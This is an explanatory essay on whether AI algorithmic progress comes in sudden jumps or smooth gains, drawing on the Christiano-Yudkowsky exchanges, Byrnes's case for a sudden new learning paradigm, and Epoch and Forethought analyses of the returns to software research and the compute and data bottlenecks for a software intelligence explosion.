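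Christiano replied that big jumps were rare even on problems with few researchers, as long as performance was measured at the problem sizes people actually run. He thought that in areas such as constraint satisfaction and graph algorithms, people usually find a decent algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that about 10 per cent of log progress on problems people care about came from big jumps and 90 per cent from relatively smooth improvement. The share from big jumps would be lower under a stricter definition of problems people care about. He added that his knowledge wasn't deep, and that what he counted as a smooth step depended on how many people were working on the problem.

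The reader offered sorting as an example, where merge sort and radix sort (which sorts numbers digit by digit) are far faster than insertion sort. The reader also gave dates from Donald Knuth's history of sorting. The 1890 US census used radix sorting, on a system that was part machine and part human. Konrad Zuse wrote down an insertion sort in 1945, the same year as von Neumann's merge sort. These dates do little to support the case for a jump, because there was no long history of insertion sorting before merge sort for it to improve on abruptly.

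The reader then argued that performance improves much more continuously than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. The reader conceded that the original claim about jumps in performance was mostly wrong, except for the early stage when a problem gets its first decent algorithm. The reader was still unsure whether the most consequential AI will depend on an idea at that stage.

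If big jumps made up 10 per cent of AI progress, as in Christiano's estimate, they would not matter much. Ten years at 3x a year is 59,000x, and a tenth of that on a log scale is 3x, so a decade of big jumps would add one ordinary year of progress. But the 10 per cent is an average over problems. Ten problems with equal total gains would have that average if nine improved smoothly and the tenth got all its gains from a single invention. The estimate doesn't show which kind of problem AI is. Another participant in the thread made the related point that a few new technologies have such large effects that they can matter most even if they are rare.

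Christiano argues that progress is smooth because a method with better prospects usually starts out worse than the established one and overtakes it later. Suppose the established method improves by 1.3x a year, while a new one starts 100 times worse but improves by 3x a year. The new method catches up after about five and a half years. The record doesn't jump then, but it starts rising by 3x a year. Three years later it has gained 27x, which would have taken the old method more than 12 years. Participants in the thread compared this with cars and horses. There were bad cars long before there were good ones, as Christiano said, but someone who had invested in horses and ignored the bad cars would still have had a nasty surprise.

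In these conversations, Yudkowsky suggested EfficientZero as a possible counterexample. The program had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, which he first thought was a 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency. An outside estimate put the gain closer to 4-fold over two years, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a normal rate of progress for software. Christiano also pointed out that just combining two earlier methods would have produced a significant improvement.

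Yudkowsky also imagined an innovation that looks like a 20 per cent improvement but makes something work that previously did not work at all, such as an AI system that keeps learning while it operates. The log gain would be tiny (0.08 in base 10), but the change in what AI can do would be large. This scenario is harder to test against history. Records of running time can't rule it out, because they cover tasks that the older algorithm could already do.

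### Byrnes's case for a sudden new paradigm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that one idea could be enough. Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects a different learning algorithm to get there, and cites the human brain as evidence that one exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

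Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Once the new algorithm can do anything that seems clearly relevant to general intelligence, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He thinks this would take at most two years, in which fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work. By his account, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

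Byrnes expects little research to separate the first impressive results from superintelligence because the algorithm he has in mind would have to work things out for itself. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks this limits them to roughly what people already know. He expects an algorithm without that head start to do nothing impressive for a long time, then to need little more than extra training to go beyond human level. He compares this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled human and then easy to take far beyond it. He argues that anyone who expects a gradual transition has to name an obstacle that would let the algorithm do impressive work but hold it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one.

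The argument depends on how close the first good version of a method comes to the best possible version. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought. According to one, researchers very quickly get close to the best performance that the available data and hardware allow. According to the other, researchers spend thousands of person-years finding a long series of improvements that add up to orders of magnitude.

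Christiano belongs to the first school and goes further than Byrnes on this point. In 2018 he wrote that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in machine learning in three years (60 person-years). The two men differ mainly over whether a new kind of AI could remain obscure until it was nearly finished.

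Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first school, since by his estimate their core learning method improved by less than 10x after the Transformer. He expects a brain-like algorithm to be perfected even faster, because it wouldn't rely on collected training data and would be cheap to test. A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues, his main source, had tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. If the other 34 gave only 1.1x each and their gains multiplied, the total would be about 26x. But gains often don't multiply, and many of the commenter's examples came after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Byrnes doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence either way.

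Byrnes's view fits about half of the older algorithms. The FFT was nearly as good as it would get from the start, while clause learning needed years of engineering. Byrnes describes the core of intelligence as "simple(ish)", which would make it more like the FFT. But he also describes a cortex with about six layers, each with its own types of cell and patterns of connection, which sounds more like a clause-learning solver. He answers that developers who got stuck could look up the details in some 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

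Another question is why nobody has already found such an algorithm, given the money to be made. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and (arguably) nuclear chain reactions. He also uses the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, to argue that a long failure to find a solution doesn't show that the solution has to be complicated. AI systems helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which at least shows that a famous problem can be solved after experts have failed for more than 160 years.

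Another of Byrnes's predictions fared badly that same autumn. He expected language models to remain research aids, in the same category as Google or a programming library. The Claude model that found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm without human input does not fit that description. If such models can also invent learning algorithms, a fast stream of small improvements might lead to the one big idea. Byrnes thinks this unlikely, but says it would barely change his concerns about what would follow the discovery.

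### The returns parameter

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, so they can improve the software further. Models of this loop usually depend on one number, which Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI calls the returns to software research and development. If doubling all the research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, the returns are r. Efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

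Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest version, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the research gets done twice as fast. Therefore

length of the next doubling = length of the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. Below 1, each takes longer and the loop fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month, the formula gives:

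| r | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Total gain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 8 months | 3 full doublings, or 8x |
| 0.8 | 1.2 months | 1.7 months | 6 full doublings, or 64x |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 12 full doublings, or 4,096x |
| 2 | 0.7 months | 0.35 months | Infinite after 3.4 months |

No real system would reach infinity, because algorithms and chips have limits. Progress that most people would call abrupt is also possible with r below the threshold of 1. At 0.8, the loop is already slowing down, but it still produces 64x in the first year.

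Ho reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. The estimates also assume software progress of 3x a year, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have criticised as too low. Ho now favours 10x and thinks this would raise the estimates several-fold. The definition of r implies a smaller increase if research effort is unchanged, because r is then proportional to the logarithm of yearly progress. Moving from 3x to 10x would multiply r by log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1.

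The same definition gives the amount of research needed for a 59,000x efficiency gain in one year. Suppose total research effort to date doubles every year while efficiency triples, so that r is about 1.58. Ten years of progress then requires a 1,024-fold increase in total effort, so achieving it in one year would take about a thousand times a normal year's research. Ten times a normal year's research would bring only a 45x gain, or about three and a half years of progress.

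Some researchers expect roughly a factor of ten at the start. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the moment when a company's AI systems could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers could alone. Because the two complement each other, together they might contribute ten times as much as the people would alone. The remaining factor of a hundred would have to come from the feedback loop.

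### The computing bottleneck

During a software intelligence explosion, hardware by definition grows slowly. This could seriously slow software progress, because some of the measured progress came from larger training runs. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got larger. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r, which Forethought accepts "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

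In the example above, r would fall from 1.58 to 0.79. The year of tenfold acceleration would bring a gain of 243x instead of 59,000x, because halving the logarithm of the gain is the same as taking the gain's square root. Halving r also nearly cancels the 2.1x correction for faster progress, leaving a factor of 1.05. With both adjustments, the estimates of r would be about where they started, some above 1 and some below.

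A shortage of computing power would also make new ideas harder to test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. AI researchers could produce thousands of such ideas and still have to wait for the few large training runs to find out which ones work at large scale.

Ho sees some ways around the bottleneck. Researchers might find innovations that give large gains without more training compute, or whose gains grow so steeply with scale that existing compute budgets are enough. He suspects that both are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. Gains from better data may depend less on scale, and Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his early 2026 review without much growth in training compute. He leans against an explosion but gives about a 15 per cent chance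 to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, or 100,000x, compared with 59,000x in the example.

### The data bottleneck

An experiment in September 2026 found that better data improved training efficiency more than better model recipes did. If that is right, the loop might run short of good data before it runs short of ideas. Forethought considered this possibility the same month and concluded that data problems would slow an explosion but not stop it.

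Forethought worries least about the amount of data. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Quality is more of a problem. So far, developers have mostly filtered out bad text or paid experts to demonstrate their skills, and both methods rely on what people already know. To surpass the best human work, AI would have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

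The other difficulty is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a handful of AI-written papers won't make up for it, because current models need many more examples than people do. An AI system might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it invents. Developers could have AI write similar material for each new technique, though this would take time and computing power.

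Forethought's main reply is that these handicaps slow every stage by about the same proportion. If each step was going to be shorter than the last, it still will be when every step takes 50 per cent longer. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

This works only if the handicap is constant. With r = 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by 41 per cent per doubling would cancel the acceleration. With r = 1.2, growth of 12 per cent would be enough. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, including that the paradigm tax should disappear once AI learns from as few examples as people do. But nobody has measured the handicap, because the conditions for doing so don't exist yet.

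### How similar are AI and classical algorithms?

Sorting is a fixed problem, and researchers can use the proved minimum number of comparisons to see how much room for improvement is left. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI, and its goals keep changing. Developers of language models wanted better predictions of text, then useful answers, then long chains of reasoning. AI may well have more room for a big idea than a field where half of the known algorithms are already asymptotically optimal.

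The research communities are also very different. One reader of Grace's survey argued that fields such as SAT solving and factoring are only weakly comparable to AI. Hundreds of researchers in those fields refine solutions to very specific problems, the reader said, whereas AI advances more through pioneers who reframe a problem and find a fairly simple design. On this view, the history of those fields makes AI progress look smoother than it is.

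AI's enormous budgets suggest that progress will come in smaller steps, since many competitors are looking for each improvement. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his view depends on this. He expects whatever leads to transformative AI to have much more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He said that a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would count against his view. A commenter replied that heavy investment doesn't guarantee that a field will be this efficient at finding improvements. Researchers may have good reasons for pursuing an odd idea that they can't easily explain to investors or to the rest of the field, so a well-funded field can still contain many projects that few people are working on.

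The most important difference is probably that AI systems learn their behaviour. A programmer can count the steps in merge sort, but nobody writes down the steps a language model follows to answer a question. New abilities can come from new data alone, and some methods are useless until models are large enough. Ho thinks it would plausibly have been a waste of time to apply reasoning training, or training on human ratings of answers, to a model as small as GPT-2. Both became very important for GPT-4 and its successors. The FFT also became useful only with larger problems, but anyone could have calculated in advance how many operations it would save on a million samples, whereas nobody has a formula for what a language model will be able to do after a given improvement.

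### Has AI progress already left its trend?

A departure from the trend would be hard to see in estimates of software progress. Ho's 80 per cent range runs from 2x to 50x a year, and the top of that range is more than five times as fast as the bottom on a log scale. Comparisons of individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which at face value implies progress of 5¹², or about 244 million x, a year.

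Some insiders report an acceleration. Amodei guesses that efficiency improves 4x a year, while his team's 2020 estimate was about 1.68x. His guess is 2.7 times as fast on a log scale, although the 2020 figure left out some kinds of efficiency that the later one may include. In Forethought's account, the overall pace held steady in 2025 because new techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up for a shortage of good internet text. In the nanoGPT contest, gains slowed sharply between January 2025 and March 2026, even as AI coding tools improved.

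The clearest break with the past is in mathematics, where the number of famous problems solved surged in 2026. This surge could have come from models that were improving no faster than before, because a model gets no credit for an open problem until it can finish the proof. If many famous problems are similarly difficult, a steadily improving model would solve almost none of them for years and then many within months. Effort also contributed to the surge, since OpenAI set its model to work on thousands of problems.
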